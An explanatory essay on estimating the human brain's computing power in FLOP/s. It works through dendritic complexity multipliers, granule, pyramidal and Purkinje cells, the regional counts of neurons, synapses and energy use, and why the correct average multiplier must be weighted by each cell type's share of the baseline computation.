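# Weighting per-neuron complexity by neuron count, synapse count or energy share in estimates of the brain's computing power

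## What is being averaged, and why an average is needed

Researchers estimate the human brain's computing power as the amount of arithmetic a computer would have to do each second to match what a brain can do. They usually express it in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. A floating point operation (FLOP) is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. Brains do not do arithmetic of this sort, so every estimate requires choosing which events in the brain matter and how many operations would reproduce the effect of each.

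Some forecasts about AI use estimates of the brain's computing power. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, bases the computing needs of the hardest human tasks on one such estimate, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the same one to judge how many digital minds could exist. The estimate comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that draws on conversations with more than 30 experts.

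FLOP/s don't measure memory or communication between chips. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) find in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that these, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains. Carlsmith sets these limits aside by imagining a computer with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy. The disputes about averaging concern only FLOP/s.

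### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and about as many other cells. A neuron has three main parts. The soma is the cell body. Dendrites branch off from it and take in signals from other neurons. The axon, a long thin fibre, carries the neuron's signal away and splits at its far end into many terminals. Each terminal meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a very narrow gap separates the two membranes.

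A neuron at rest holds a voltage of around −70 millivolts across its membrane. When incoming signals push the voltage up to about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps, which is called a spike. The spike runs down the axon, and at each synapse it can release chemicals that cross the gap to the receiving cell and slightly raise or lower its voltage. The size of that shift is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event.

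### Two ways to cost the parts

An estimate can start with a count of synaptic events. Carlsmith takes 1e14 to 1e15 synapses (1e14 is a one followed by 14 zeros), each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 1e13 to 1e15 events per second. The brain's limited energy supply keeps the firing rate low. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Each event requires at least one FLOP, since a computer can capture its immediate effect by adding the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving cell.

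Alternatively, the estimator can assign every neuron a fixed number of FLOPs per time step, whether or not any spikes arrive. The number depends on the equations used to update the neuron's state. A compact spiking model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic description of how ions cross the membrane, need 120 FLOPs per neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the same number of neurons.

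These two routes give similar estimates because two ratios nearly cancel. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a time-step model updates each neuron a thousand times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less.

Carlsmith puts the pieces together in one formula:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

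Standard neuron signalling covers synaptic events and firing decisions, where a firing decision is the process that turns a cell's inputs into spikes or silence. Carlsmith allows 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for each. Learning, which is mostly change in synaptic weights, stays within the same range because he assigns it at most 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. The remaining mechanisms include chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and direct electrical junctions between cells. Carlsmith guesses that these add little, partly because most are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes.

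The overall range is therefore 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with a best guess near 1e15. Carlsmith calls the ends of the range "neither principled nor fully independent". The range covers models that seemed plausible and is not a confidence interval. In a shorter summary of the report, Carlsmith puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

### From a baseline to a multiplier

Every neuron model so far ignores the shape of the cell. It treats dendrites as plain wires that deliver inputs to the soma, where a single calculation determines whether the neuron fires. This simplification is called a point neuron. In real dendrites, inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local electrical event that the same inputs would not if they were spread across several branches. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) gives a toy example with six inputs, three on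 each of two branches, and a 6% chance of firing by default. If all three inputs on one branch are active together, the chance rises to 46%, and if all six are active, it rises to 86%. Four active inputs, two on each branch, leave it at 6%. The best model that scores each input separately and adds up the scores recovers only 55% of the information that the inputs carry about the output.

These effects are called dendritic computation, and it is still unclear how much they matter in a working brain. Many of the results come from tissue in a dish, as Carlsmith notes, though one set of recordings in living animals found that dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as somas. Cell shape may also affect learning. Petrovici (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, argues that separate dendritic compartments can let synapses compute error signals locally, which would move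 some of the extra computation into the learning term.

To see how much computation dendrites might add, Carlsmith compares two models of a cell with 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 FLOPs per non-linear step, such as a threshold. The point neuron adds the 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step, for 1,010 FLOPs. The other model sorts the inputs into 10 dendritic sub-units of 100 each and applies a non-linear step to each sum. It then adds the ten results at the soma and applies a final non-linear step, for 1,120 FLOPs. The ratio, about 1.1, is a complexity multiplier, which is the computation needed to model a real neuron divided by the baseline, the computation needed for a chosen simple model of it.

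The size of a multiplier depends heavily on the baseline. The figure of 1,010 FLOPs assumes that the computer adds all 1,000 inputs at every time step. If it instead uses a FLOP only when a spike arrives, 1,000 synapses each receiving one spike per second need one FLOP per millisecond. The computer must still recalculate the sub-units and the soma every millisecond, which takes 120 FLOPs, so the same ten sub-units multiply the FLOPs required by 121.

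The same care applies when the complexity lies in the membrane rather than the branches. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) starts its fruit-fly estimate by multiplying the number of neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second. This gives 1e9 FLOP/s, or 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, to which it applies a further factor for the processes inside each cell. A Hodgkin-Huxley-type model needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, so the matching multiplier is 120. Using 1.2 million as the multiplier would overstate the total by a factor of 10,000.

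Multipliers can also be far larger than these. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain at 1e16 FLOP/s, but estimates that including dendrites and then the slower chemical and glial processes would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. Carlsmith discusses at length a study in which researchers needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to imitate one detailed model of a cortical cell.

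### Three very different cells

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that a dendrite cannot perform more non-linear steps than it has inputs, because it is a branching tree. Not every expert accepted the argument, but if it is even roughly right, the number of inputs limits how much dendrites can add to a neuron's computation, and that number varies between neurons by a factor of tens of thousands.

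Granule cells sit in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* reports that their cell bodies are only 5 to 10 micrometres across and that they have four short dendrites on average, each ending in a claw that typically receives a single input from a mossy fibre, an axon from elsewhere in the nervous system. A dendrite with one input has little to combine. What the cells compute is still unknown. *Convergence of pontine and proprioceptive streams onto multimodal cerebellar granule cells* describes them as simple neurons that might filter out noise, by firing only when several inputs agree, or might mix signals from different senses.

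The pyramidal cell is the main excitatory neuron (one whose spikes push other cells towards firing) of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. It has thousands of synapses on a long branching tree. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the branches differ in their distance from the soma, their electrical properties, how their synapses cluster and how readily they produce electrical events of their own. Some branches can respond to either of two inputs but not to both at once. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains that this happens because too much simultaneous input can shut the channels that produce a dendritic spike. Most of the experimental evidence for large multipliers comes from this type of cell.

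Purkinje cells are few and very large. A human has about 15 million of them, by the estimate in *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, and they provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex. Granule cells converge on them at a ratio of about 100,000 to one, as *New roles for the cerebellum in health and disease* describes, and each Purkinje cell also receives a single powerful fibre from the brainstem. No other neuron receives as many synapses. By the tree argument, a Purkinje cell could do far more dendritic computation than a pyramidal cell, which could do far more than a granule cell.

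On the baseline of one FLOP per synaptic event, with one spike per second at every synapse, a granule cell takes 4 FLOP/s, a pyramidal cell with 5,000 synapses takes 5,000, and a Purkinje cell takes 100,000. The real gap is probably smaller, because most of the Purkinje cell's inputs come from granule cells, which are quiet much of the time. On the other baseline, which uses Izhikevich's model for every neuron, all three take 13,000 FLOP/s.

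Suppose pyramidal cells turn out to need 100 times the Izhikevich cost, or 1.3 million FLOP/s, and we apply that multiplier to every neuron. The Purkinje cell then gets 13 FLOPs for each incoming spike, which looks low for a cell with so large a tree, while the granule cell gets 325,000. This is possible in principle. Carlsmith points out that a small input can take an immense amount of work, and gives the example of a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to factor. But nobody has suggested that granule cells do anything similar, and they make up around half of the brain's neurons, so measurements on pyramidal cells are not enough to justify applying the multiplier to them.

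### Three ways to take the average

Researchers need an average because they don't know the complexity of every cell type. If they did, they could compute a cell-type sum by multiplying the number of neurons of each type by that type's complexity and adding the results. But they cannot yet record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, and detailed models exist mainly for a few well-studied types, such as pyramidal cells and the output cells of the retina. To estimate a figure for the whole brain, they either use one such cell as a template for all the others or choose an average multiplier.

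A neuron-weighted average counts every neuron equally, a synapse-weighted average counts each neuron in proportion to the synapses it receives, and an energy-weighted average counts each neuron, or each region, in proportion to the energy it uses. These averages can differ even though each is valid, as happens with class sizes. In a school with nine classes of 10 pupils and one class of 210, the average class size is 30 when weighted by class and 150 when weighted by pupil.

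In the brain the gap can be much wider. If there are 50 billion granule cells with four synapses each and 15 million Purkinje cells with 100,000 each, the granule cells outnumber the Purkinje cells by more than 3,000 to one but receive only 200 billion synapses, compared with 1.5 trillion for the Purkinje cells. If the granule cell has a multiplier of 1 and the Purkinje cell, for illustration, has a multiplier of 1,000, the neuron-weighted average is 1.3 and the synapse-weighted average is about 880.

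Weighting by energy use can also give a different average from weighting by neuron count. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but, on Carlsmith's reading of the evidence, accounts for less than 10% of its energy use. If the multiplier is 1 in the cerebellum and 100 everywhere else, the neuron-weighted average is about 21 and the energy-weighted average is above 90.

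## How neurons, synapses and energy are shared out across the brain

The evidence for the cerebellum's shares of neurons, synapses and energy varies in quality. Anatomists have counted neurons and weighed tissue in the same brains, region by region. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so researchers estimate a region's total by multiplying its number of cells by the number of inputs per cell. Estimates of energy shares combine scans of living volunteers with brain weights measured in other people after death.

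| Region | Neurons | Synapses received | Mass | Energy use at rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the white matter under it | 16 billion (19%) | about 1.5e14 (87–94%) | 1,233 g (82%) | 78–84% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion (80%) | 3e12 to 1.5e13 (2–9%) | 154 g (10%) | 6–13% |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 billion (1%) | perhaps 6e12 (4%) | 118 g (8%) | about 10% |

White matter consists mostly of axons running between regions and contains few neuron bodies. The "rest of the brain" means the basal ganglia, the thalamus and nearby structures, and the upper brainstem.

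### Neurons and mass

Textbooks long said that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes an informal survey of senior neuroscientists. Most believed the number was already known, but none could name an original source for it.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009), which examined the brains of four men who had died aged 50 to 71 without neurological disease. Neurons are hard to count in slices of tissue because their density varies so much from place to place, so the team counted cell nuclei suspended in liquid instead. They separated each brain into cortex, cerebellum and the rest, ground the tissue up in detergent until only loose nuclei remained, and shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly. They then counted the nuclei in a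 small measured volume and calculated the total for the whole region. To tell neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and recorded what fraction of at least 500 nuclei it marked.

The brains counted had an average of 86.1 billion neurons (standard deviation 8.1 billion). The cerebellum had 69.0 billion (standard deviation 6.7 billion), the cortex 16.3 billion (standard deviation 2.2 billion) and the rest of the brain about 0.7 billion. Nearly all of the cerebellum's neurons are granule cells, so by this count the round figure of 50 billion granule cells, half of a 100-billion-neuron brain, is too low.

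The average of 86 billion neurons comes from only four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the published mean, standard deviation and range to calculate the four individual totals as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same counting technique on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of only 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 g against 1,509 g for the men's. If neuron count rose in proportion to weight, adjusting for weight would raise the women's average to about 79 billion, much closer to the men's. But among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest, so Goriely doubts that weight explains the difference. It could also be due to age, sex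 or small differences in dissection.

Roberto Lent, who co-authored the 2009 count and whose group also produced the lower one, defends the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). He answers criticism of the sample size partly by pointing to the difficulty of working with human brains after death, and he recommends caution in using any such number. His defence of the experiment is fair, but it doesn't narrow the interval. The nine brains are compatible with a whole-brain count anywhere from about 60 to 100 billion neurons.

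Estimates of the cerebellum's share of the brain's neurons vary less than estimates of the total. A 1988 compilation, cited in Herculano-Houzel's 2009 review, put 70 billion of 85 billion neurons in the cerebellum, or 82%. Later counts from microscope sections found 101 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 21 to 26 billion in the cortex, which raises the total above 120 billion but leaves the cerebellum's share at about 80%.

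Mixing sources can give the cerebellum a lower share of the brain's neurons. BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists a study of tissue sections that found an average of 21 billion neurons in the neocortex (the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex), with a range of 15 to 31 billion across individuals. The same entry gives another 5 to 8 billion for the hippocampal region, basal ganglia and thalamus. Combining the central values of these figures with 69 billion neurons in the cerebellum puts the cerebellum's share at about 71%. The best single figure is still 80%, but 70% is possible.

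Both ways of counting have known faults. According to *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a 2026 comparison of mouse and human tissue, they either lose information about the cortical layers or favour some cell types over others. For example, the antibody for NeuN does not mark Purkinje cells or several other groups of neurons, including those of the inferior olive in the brainstem. Azevedo and colleagues therefore counted every Purkinje cell as non-neuronal. Including the 15 million Purkinje cells would raise the total of 69 billion neurons by only about 0.02%, but omitting them matters a good deal for synapses because they receive most of the synapses in the cerebellum.

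Mass is the easiest of these quantities to measure, and the main difficulty is deciding where to draw the boundaries. The four brains weighed 1,509 g on average (standard deviation 299 g). The dissectors left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the cut at autopsy varied from case to case. The cortex makes up 82% of the mass only when its white matter is included. Cortical grey matter, which contains the cortex's neuron bodies and most of its synapses, is 42% of the brain, or about 634 g. Excluding the cerebral white matter raises the cerebellum's share of the mass from 10% to 17%.

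### Synapses

A common figure for the neocortex is 1.5e14 synapses, but an estimate by Sarpeshkar, one of the earlier ones Carlsmith collects, assumes 2.4e14 for the cortex. With 16.3 billion neurons, these totals give about 9,200 and 14,700 synapses per neuron.

Some of the variation in published totals comes from the arithmetic. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 paper on how much storage a record of every synapse would need, multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons. That is correct if the figure per neuron includes both the synapses a cell receives and those it makes on others. A synapse-weighted average counts only the synapses a neuron receives, so each synapse is already counted once, and halving the total would miss half of them.

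For the cerebellum, a first estimate needs only two cell types:

Cerebellar synapses = 69 billion granule cells × 4 + 15 million Purkinje cells × inputs per Purkinje cell

The four inputs per granule cell are excitatory, and Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) also use four in their model of the rat in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. Together the granule cells receive about 2.8e11 synapses, far fewer than the neocortex's 1.5e14, so the cerebellum's share of synapses depends almost entirely on the Purkinje cells.

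By an older figure, each human Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 inputs. If so, Purkinje cells receive 3e12 synapses and the whole cerebellum receives 3.3e12, which is 2.1% of the combined total for the cerebellum and neocortex. Granule cells make up more than 99% of the cerebellum's neurons but receive 8% of its synapses.

Recent anatomy suggests that 200,000 is too low. Anatomists stained Purkinje cells in donated human brains and traced the complete dendrites of five cells. Total dendrite length averaged 64 millimetres per cell, about eleven times the length in a mouse and several times the 10 to 20 millimetres in earlier human reports. They also counted dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, and found 6.8 per micrometre. Multiplying the two averages gives about 430,000 spines per cell.

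The group's extrapolation of 500,000 to 1 million inputs extends above the spine count because one spine can hold more than one synapse. About 7% of the spines were branched, with room for two. Another 10% or so were clusters, a form the group had not seen described before, in which one large head carries around five swellings. If every swelling is a synapse, half a million spines would carry more than 700,000 synapses. But the swellings are close to the smallest size the microscope could resolve, and it could not show whether each one is a working contact. The lower end of the range is therefore much better supported than the upper end.

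If each Purkinje cell receives 500,000 inputs, the cerebellum has 7.8e12 synapses and its share rises to 4.9%. With a million inputs per cell, it has 1.5e13 synapses and its share is 9.2%. Adding a rough allowance for the rest of the brain lowers these shares only slightly.

Spine density is the least certain number in this calculation. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells*, which combines reconstructed cells with electrical recordings from living human tissue, uses 2 spines per micrometre for both species and concludes that a human cell has about 7.5 times as many spines as a mouse cell. At that density, even a 64-millimetre dendrite would carry only 127,000 spines, and the cerebellum's share would be 1.4%. Published densities for rodents also vary, from 1 or 2 per micrometre up to about 17. These disagreements probably come more from how people count very small objects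 than from real differences between cells.

Using the rodent input count for human cells would be worse. A mouse Purkinje cell has roughly 30,000 to 40,000 spines, and Howarth and colleagues assume about 26,000 active inputs in the rat. If human Purkinje cells had 30,000 inputs, the cerebellum's share would be about 0.5%, and granule cells would receive nearly 40% of its synapses. Human cells are probably different. Pusdekar (2026), in *Purkinje cells evolved to have increasingly complex architecture*, reports on a comparison of 11 primate species in which a growing proportion of these cells acquired several main dendrites in humans and other apes. Christian Hansel, an investigator on the study, says that this opens the cell up and makes room for more synaptic input.

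A second check on these figures is to calculate how many synapses each granule cell would have to make on Purkinje cells, since granule cell axons supply nearly all of a Purkinje cell's inputs. There are about 4,600 granule cells for each Purkinje cell, but a Purkinje cell can still have hundreds of thousands of inputs because each granule cell's axon is long and passes through the dendrites of many Purkinje cells. Each granule cell would have to make 43 synapses on Purkinje cells for every Purkinje cell to have 200,000 inputs, 109 for 500,000 and 217 for a million.

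Several other uncertainties affect the share, and they don't all push the same way:

- The number of Purkinje cells counts as much as the inputs per cell. If there were 30 million rather than 15 million, the top of the range would rise from 9% to about 17%.
- The formula leaves out the cerebellum's inhibitory neurons, which also receive synapses from granule cells. Suppose there are ten of them for every Purkinje cell, with 3,000 inputs each. They would add 30,000 synapses per Purkinje cell, which is noticeable next to 200,000 and minor next to a million.
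- With 2.4e14 synapses in the cortex, the range for the cerebellum falls from 2–9% to about 1–6%.

The number of synapses in the rest of the brain is even harder to estimate. The table's figure of 4% of the total, or about 6e12 synapses, is a guess that assumes the 0.7 billion neurons there each receive as many synapses as the average cortical neuron. The section-based counts put far more neurons in these regions, partly because they include the hippocampus. If there were 5 to 8 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, they would have 3.5e13 to 5.6e13 synapses, but this would only lower the upper estimate of the cerebellum's share from 9% to about 7%.

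### Energy

The brain runs mainly on glucose, and positron emission tomography (PET) can measure how fast each region takes it up. A volunteer receives an injection of a radioactive form of glucose, and the scanner records where it accumulates. In *Metabolic Rates in Small Brain Nuclei Determined by High-Resolution PET*, Heiss, Habedank and colleagues (2004) used this method on nine healthy people who lay awake with their eyes closed. Their scanner could separate points about 2 millimetres apart, so it distinguished grey matter from white better than earlier machines did.

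The cerebellum uses nearly as much energy per gram as the cortex. The cortex used 33.5 micromoles of glucose per 100 g of tissue each minute, the cerebellum 29.8 and white matter 12.3. The deep structures varied, with 40.2 in the putamen and 36.6 in the thalamus but only 22.8 in the substantia nigra, a small midbrain nucleus.

Multiplying these rates by the masses from Azevedo and colleagues gives each region's consumption. The 634 g of cortical grey matter use about 212 micromoles a minute, and the 599 g of white matter under it use about 74. The cerebellum's 154 g use 46. If the remaining 118 g average 30 micromoles a minute per 100 g, they use 35. The total is then 367 micromoles a minute, of which the cerebellum uses 12.5%.

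This share is probably a little too high, because the cerebellum contains white matter and the measured rate likely reflects mostly grey matter. If a fifth of the cerebellum's mass were white matter with a rate of 12.3, its share would be 11%, and if a third were, it would be 10%. But the brain's total also includes energy used by cerebral white matter, which computes little in most models. Excluding that energy raises the cerebellum's share to nearly 16%, or somewhat less if the cerebellum's own white matter is excluded too.

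The absolute rates depend on a conversion constant that corrects for the difference between the tracer and ordinary glucose, and laboratories have used different values for it. This has almost no effect on the shares, because the constant multiplies every region's rate equally and cancels. Blurring does affect them. A scanner with poor resolution mixes the signal from a thin strip of grey matter with that of its surroundings, which lowers the grey-matter reading and raises the white-matter one. PET scans from the 1980s gave the cerebellum about 74% of the brain's average rate per gram in young adults and 67% in elderly ones. Multiplied by the cerebellum's 10% share of brain mass, those ratios give only 7 to 8% of the energy. The newer figures are more credible, because blurring would badly distort readings from the cerebellum's thin folds.

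Howarth and colleagues cite measurements in conscious rats of 20.5 micromoles of ATP (the molecule cells use as fuel) per gram per minute in the cerebellum and 33 to 50 in the grey matter of the cerebral cortex. If the human cerebellum used energy at the same fraction of the cortical rate, its share would also be lower, at 6 to 9%. The PET scans give a much higher ratio for humans, about 0.9, so the rat figures are best treated as a lower bound.

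A third way to estimate the cerebellum's share of the brain's energy use is from the energy used per neuron. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided glucose use by neuron counts in three rodents and three primates, including humans. Average glucose use per neuron, including the glia that support it, was about 17 times as high in the cortex as in the cerebellum, and within each structure it stayed fairly constant across species. Multiplying the cerebellar average by the 69 billion neurons in the human cerebellum gives 60 micromoles a minute, or 13% of the 468 that the same paper assigns to the whole human brain. Varying the use per neuron by one standard deviation gives a range of 8 to 18%. The estimate agrees with the PET result, but it is weaker as independent evidence than a scan because it applies an average over six species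 to one of them.

Carlsmith inferred indirectly, without regional scans of this kind, that the cerebellum uses under 10% of the brain's energy. The best human measurements suggest slightly more, between 10 and 13%, and the older scans and the rat data suggest slightly less. The difference has little effect on the energy-weighted average. In the earlier example, with a multiplier of 100 everywhere outside the cerebellum, a share of 12.5% lowers that average from above 90 to about 88.

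The volunteers were resting, and a busier cerebellum would use more energy, though perhaps not much more. In the rat model by Howarth and colleagues, doubling the granule cells' firing rate from 3 to 6 spikes per second raises the energy the cerebellar cortex uses for signalling by 17%. Even if the whole human cerebellum's energy use rose by 17% while the rest of the brain's stayed the same, the cerebellum's share would rise only from 12.5% to about 14%.

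## Which average is correct: the arithmetic

An average multiplier is correct if multiplying it by the baseline total gives the same result as estimating the computing power of each type of neuron separately and adding up the estimates. This condition determines the weights before anyone has measured the multipliers.

### The weights come from the baseline

Suppose a brain has several types of neuron. There are Nₖ neurons of type k, the baseline costs bₖ FLOP/s for each of them, and a model good enough to replace the real cell costs mₖ times as much. The true total is

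Total = Σ Nₖ × bₖ × mₖ

where Σ means a sum over all the types. Before allowing for complexity, an estimator has only the baseline total, B = Σ Nₖ × bₖ. The correct average multiplier, M, turns B into the true total, so it equals the true total divided by B:

M = Σ (Nₖ × bₖ / B) × mₖ

The term in brackets is type k's share of the baseline cost. That share is the correct weight, and it changes whenever the baseline does.

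| Baseline | Baseline cost of one neuron | Correct weight for a type |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per neuron per time step | Same for every neuron | Its number of neurons |
| Fixed cost per synapse per time step | Proportional to the synapses it receives | Its number of synapses |
| One FLOP per synaptic event | Synapses received × spikes arriving at each per second | Its number of synaptic events |
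| Fixed cost per spike fired | Proportional to its own firing rate | The number of spikes it fires |

When every neuron needs the same baseline compute b, as in Izhikevich's model at 13,000 FLOP/s, b cancels, leaving only the neuron counts. Weighting by plain synapse count is exact for simulations that update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith notes that some experts estimate compute this way by default, which gives 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second at a resolution of 1 millisecond.

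If each synaptic event counts as one FLOP, weighting by synapse count is correct only if the average synapse receives spikes at the same rate in every type of neuron. Otherwise the estimator has to multiply each type's synapse count by the rate at which spikes arrive at those synapses. That rate depends on the cells sending the spikes, so for Purkinje cells it is mostly the firing rate of granule cells.

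A less familiar option is to weight neuron types by the number of spikes they fire. On Carlsmith's reading, a 2010 estimate by Sarpeshkar counts 1,200 FLOPs, the amount needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond, only when a neuron fires. This is equivalent to weighting by neuron count if all types fire equally often, and otherwise gives more weight to types that fire more often.

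Energy weights give the exact average only if each neuron type's baseline computation is proportional to the energy it uses. None of the four baselines in the table guarantees that.

### One set of cells, two baselines

A worked example needs cell counts, and the usual count of 15 million Purkinje cells is probably too low. *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum* (Fichtl, Büttner and colleagues, 2018) lists adult averages of 11.2 to 15.3 million, but these are for one half of the cerebellum. Doubling them gives 22 to 31 million for the whole cerebellum, with all but one of the counts near 30 million.

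The estimated number of inputs per cell has instead fallen. In *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025) reject the old figure of a million spines and estimate an average of about 360,000, with a range of 300,000 to 500,000. The spine count is a fair substitute for the number of inputs because, in mice, about 7% of spines have no partner but another 15% have two heads with a fibre on each, so the two corrections partly cancel.

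Thirty million cells with 360,000 inputs each receive 1.08e13 synapses in total. Adding the granule cells' inputs brings the cerebellum's count to 1.1e13, or 6.6% of a whole-brain total of 1.67e14. The average neuron in the whole brain receives about 1,940 synapses.

Suppose that an adequate model of a cortical neuron requires 130,000 FLOP/s and that every other neuron needs only the 13,000 FLOP/s of Izhikevich's model. Both baselines below use these figures and assume that each synapse receives one spike per second.

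| | Cost (FLOP/s) | Multiplier on a 13,000 FLOP/s baseline | Multiplier on a baseline of 1 FLOP per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical neuron (9,200 synapses) | 130,000 | 10 | 14 |
| Granule cell (4 synapses) | 13,000 | 1 | 3,250 |
| Purkinje cell (360,000 synapses) | 13,000 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neuron elsewhere (about 8,600 synapses) | 13,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Baseline total | | 1.12e15 | 1.67e14 |
| Correct average multiplier | | 2.7 | 18 |
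| Baseline total × average | | 3.0e15 | 3.0e15 |

The two calculations agree because the multipliers changed along with the weights. For example, a granule cell looks simple on one baseline but has a multiplier of 3,250 on the other. The Purkinje cell's multiplier of 0.04 shows that its assumed computation is too low, because 13,000 FLOP/s isn't enough to add up 360,000 inputs a second.

Taking multipliers from one column and weights from the other gives the wrong total. For example, applying synapse weights to the first column's multipliers gives an average of 9.1. Multiplying that by the 13,000 FLOP/s baseline and the number of neurons gives 1.0e16 FLOP/s, more than three times the correct figure.

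### Baselines with two parts

Real simulations usually pay for both neurons and events. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, write the cost of simulating one second of activity as

Cost = c_U × N / dt + c_P × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The computation needed to update a neuron's state once is c_U, and the computation needed to deliver one spike is c_P. If neurons fire once per second on average, have 10,000 synapses each and are updated every 0.1 milliseconds, each receives an average of one spike per step. An update usually takes more computation than a delivery, so updates probably account for most of the total even in a densely connected network.

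That conclusion applies to the average neuron, but the balance between updates and spike deliveries varies greatly by neuron type. In Izhikevich's model, updating each neuron takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond. Spike deliveries add 0.004 for a granule cell, about 9 for a cortical neuron and 360 for a Purkinje cell. Cortical neurons then account for 28% of the baseline for updates and deliveries combined, so a cortical multiplier of 10 gives a correct average multiplier of 3.5.

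But this assumes that the multiplier applies to both parts, and it may not. Delivering a spike is essentially one addition, and Brette and colleagues point out that the computation it requires doesn't grow with the complexity of the neuron model, whereas the computation for an update does. If the factor of 10 applies only to updates, the correct average over the combined baseline falls to 2.5. A two-part baseline therefore needs a separate multiplier for each part, with neuron weights for updates and event weights for deliveries.

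The correct weights also depend on the simulation algorithm. The figures above assume a simulation that updates every neuron at every time step. Brette and colleagues also describe event-driven methods, which update a neuron only when it receives or emits a spike. With these methods, a granule cell with four inputs, each active once a second, needs only a handful of updates a second, compared with a thousand in a simulation with millisecond steps. This removes most of the cell's computation, so the correct weights depend less on the number of neurons and more on the number of events. Event-driven methods are generally harder to program and suit fewer models.

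Energy weights match an odd baseline, with a fixed amount of computation per neuron plus an amount per synaptic event. Glucose use per neuron is 17 times as high in the cortex as in the cerebellum on Herculano-Houzel's averages, and about 26 times as high on human scans and tissue weights. The same ratio for computation would be 1 if every neuron needed the same FLOP/s, and 57 if FLOP/s were proportional to synaptic events. To reproduce the energy ratio, the baseline would need one FLOP per event plus a fixed 200 to 400 FLOP/s per neuron, which is at most a thirtieth of what Izhikevich's model needs.

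Part of the reason is how neurons use energy. *Synapses*, a review of the subject, describes an early energy budget for rat neocortex that attributed 47% to spikes, 34% to currents in receiving cells, 13% to resting voltages and 6% to recycling transmitter and moving calcium. Later work lowered the share for spikes. A neuron supplies the energy for its own spikes, but a baseline of one FLOP per event assigns the FLOP for each arriving spike to the receiving neuron. For a granule cell, which has few inputs and a long axon, the two methods give very different results.

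### Skipping the average

Some research gives the cost of a cell directly in FLOP/s, as with the 1.2 million for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. If cₖ is the absolute cost of one neuron of type k, then cₖ = bₖ × mₖ, and the total becomes

Total = Σ Nₖ × cₖ

The baseline drops out, leaving the cell-type sum, which needs no weighting. An estimator who still wants a single average complexity per cell must average over neurons, because that average will be multiplied by the number of neurons.

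For example, if we use the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron outside the cerebellum and the Izhikevich model for every cerebellar neuron, the cortex requires 2.0e16 FLOP/s, the cerebellum 9e14 and the rest of the brain 8e14, for a total of 2.1e16. Using Hodgkin-Huxley everywhere would require 1.0e17 FLOP/s, four fifths of it for the cerebellum.

A sum also lets a reader trace an error to the assumption that caused it. If granule cells really need ten times the computation of the Izhikevich model, the total rises by 38%, and only the granule cell figure has to change. It also makes assumptions about Purkinje cells easy to check. There are about 540 cortical neurons for each Purkinje cell, so Purkinje cells as a group need as much computation as the cortex only if each needs 540 times as much as a cortical neuron. A Purkinje cell has 39 times as many synapses as a cortical neuron, so it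 would have to do 14 times as much computation per synapse.

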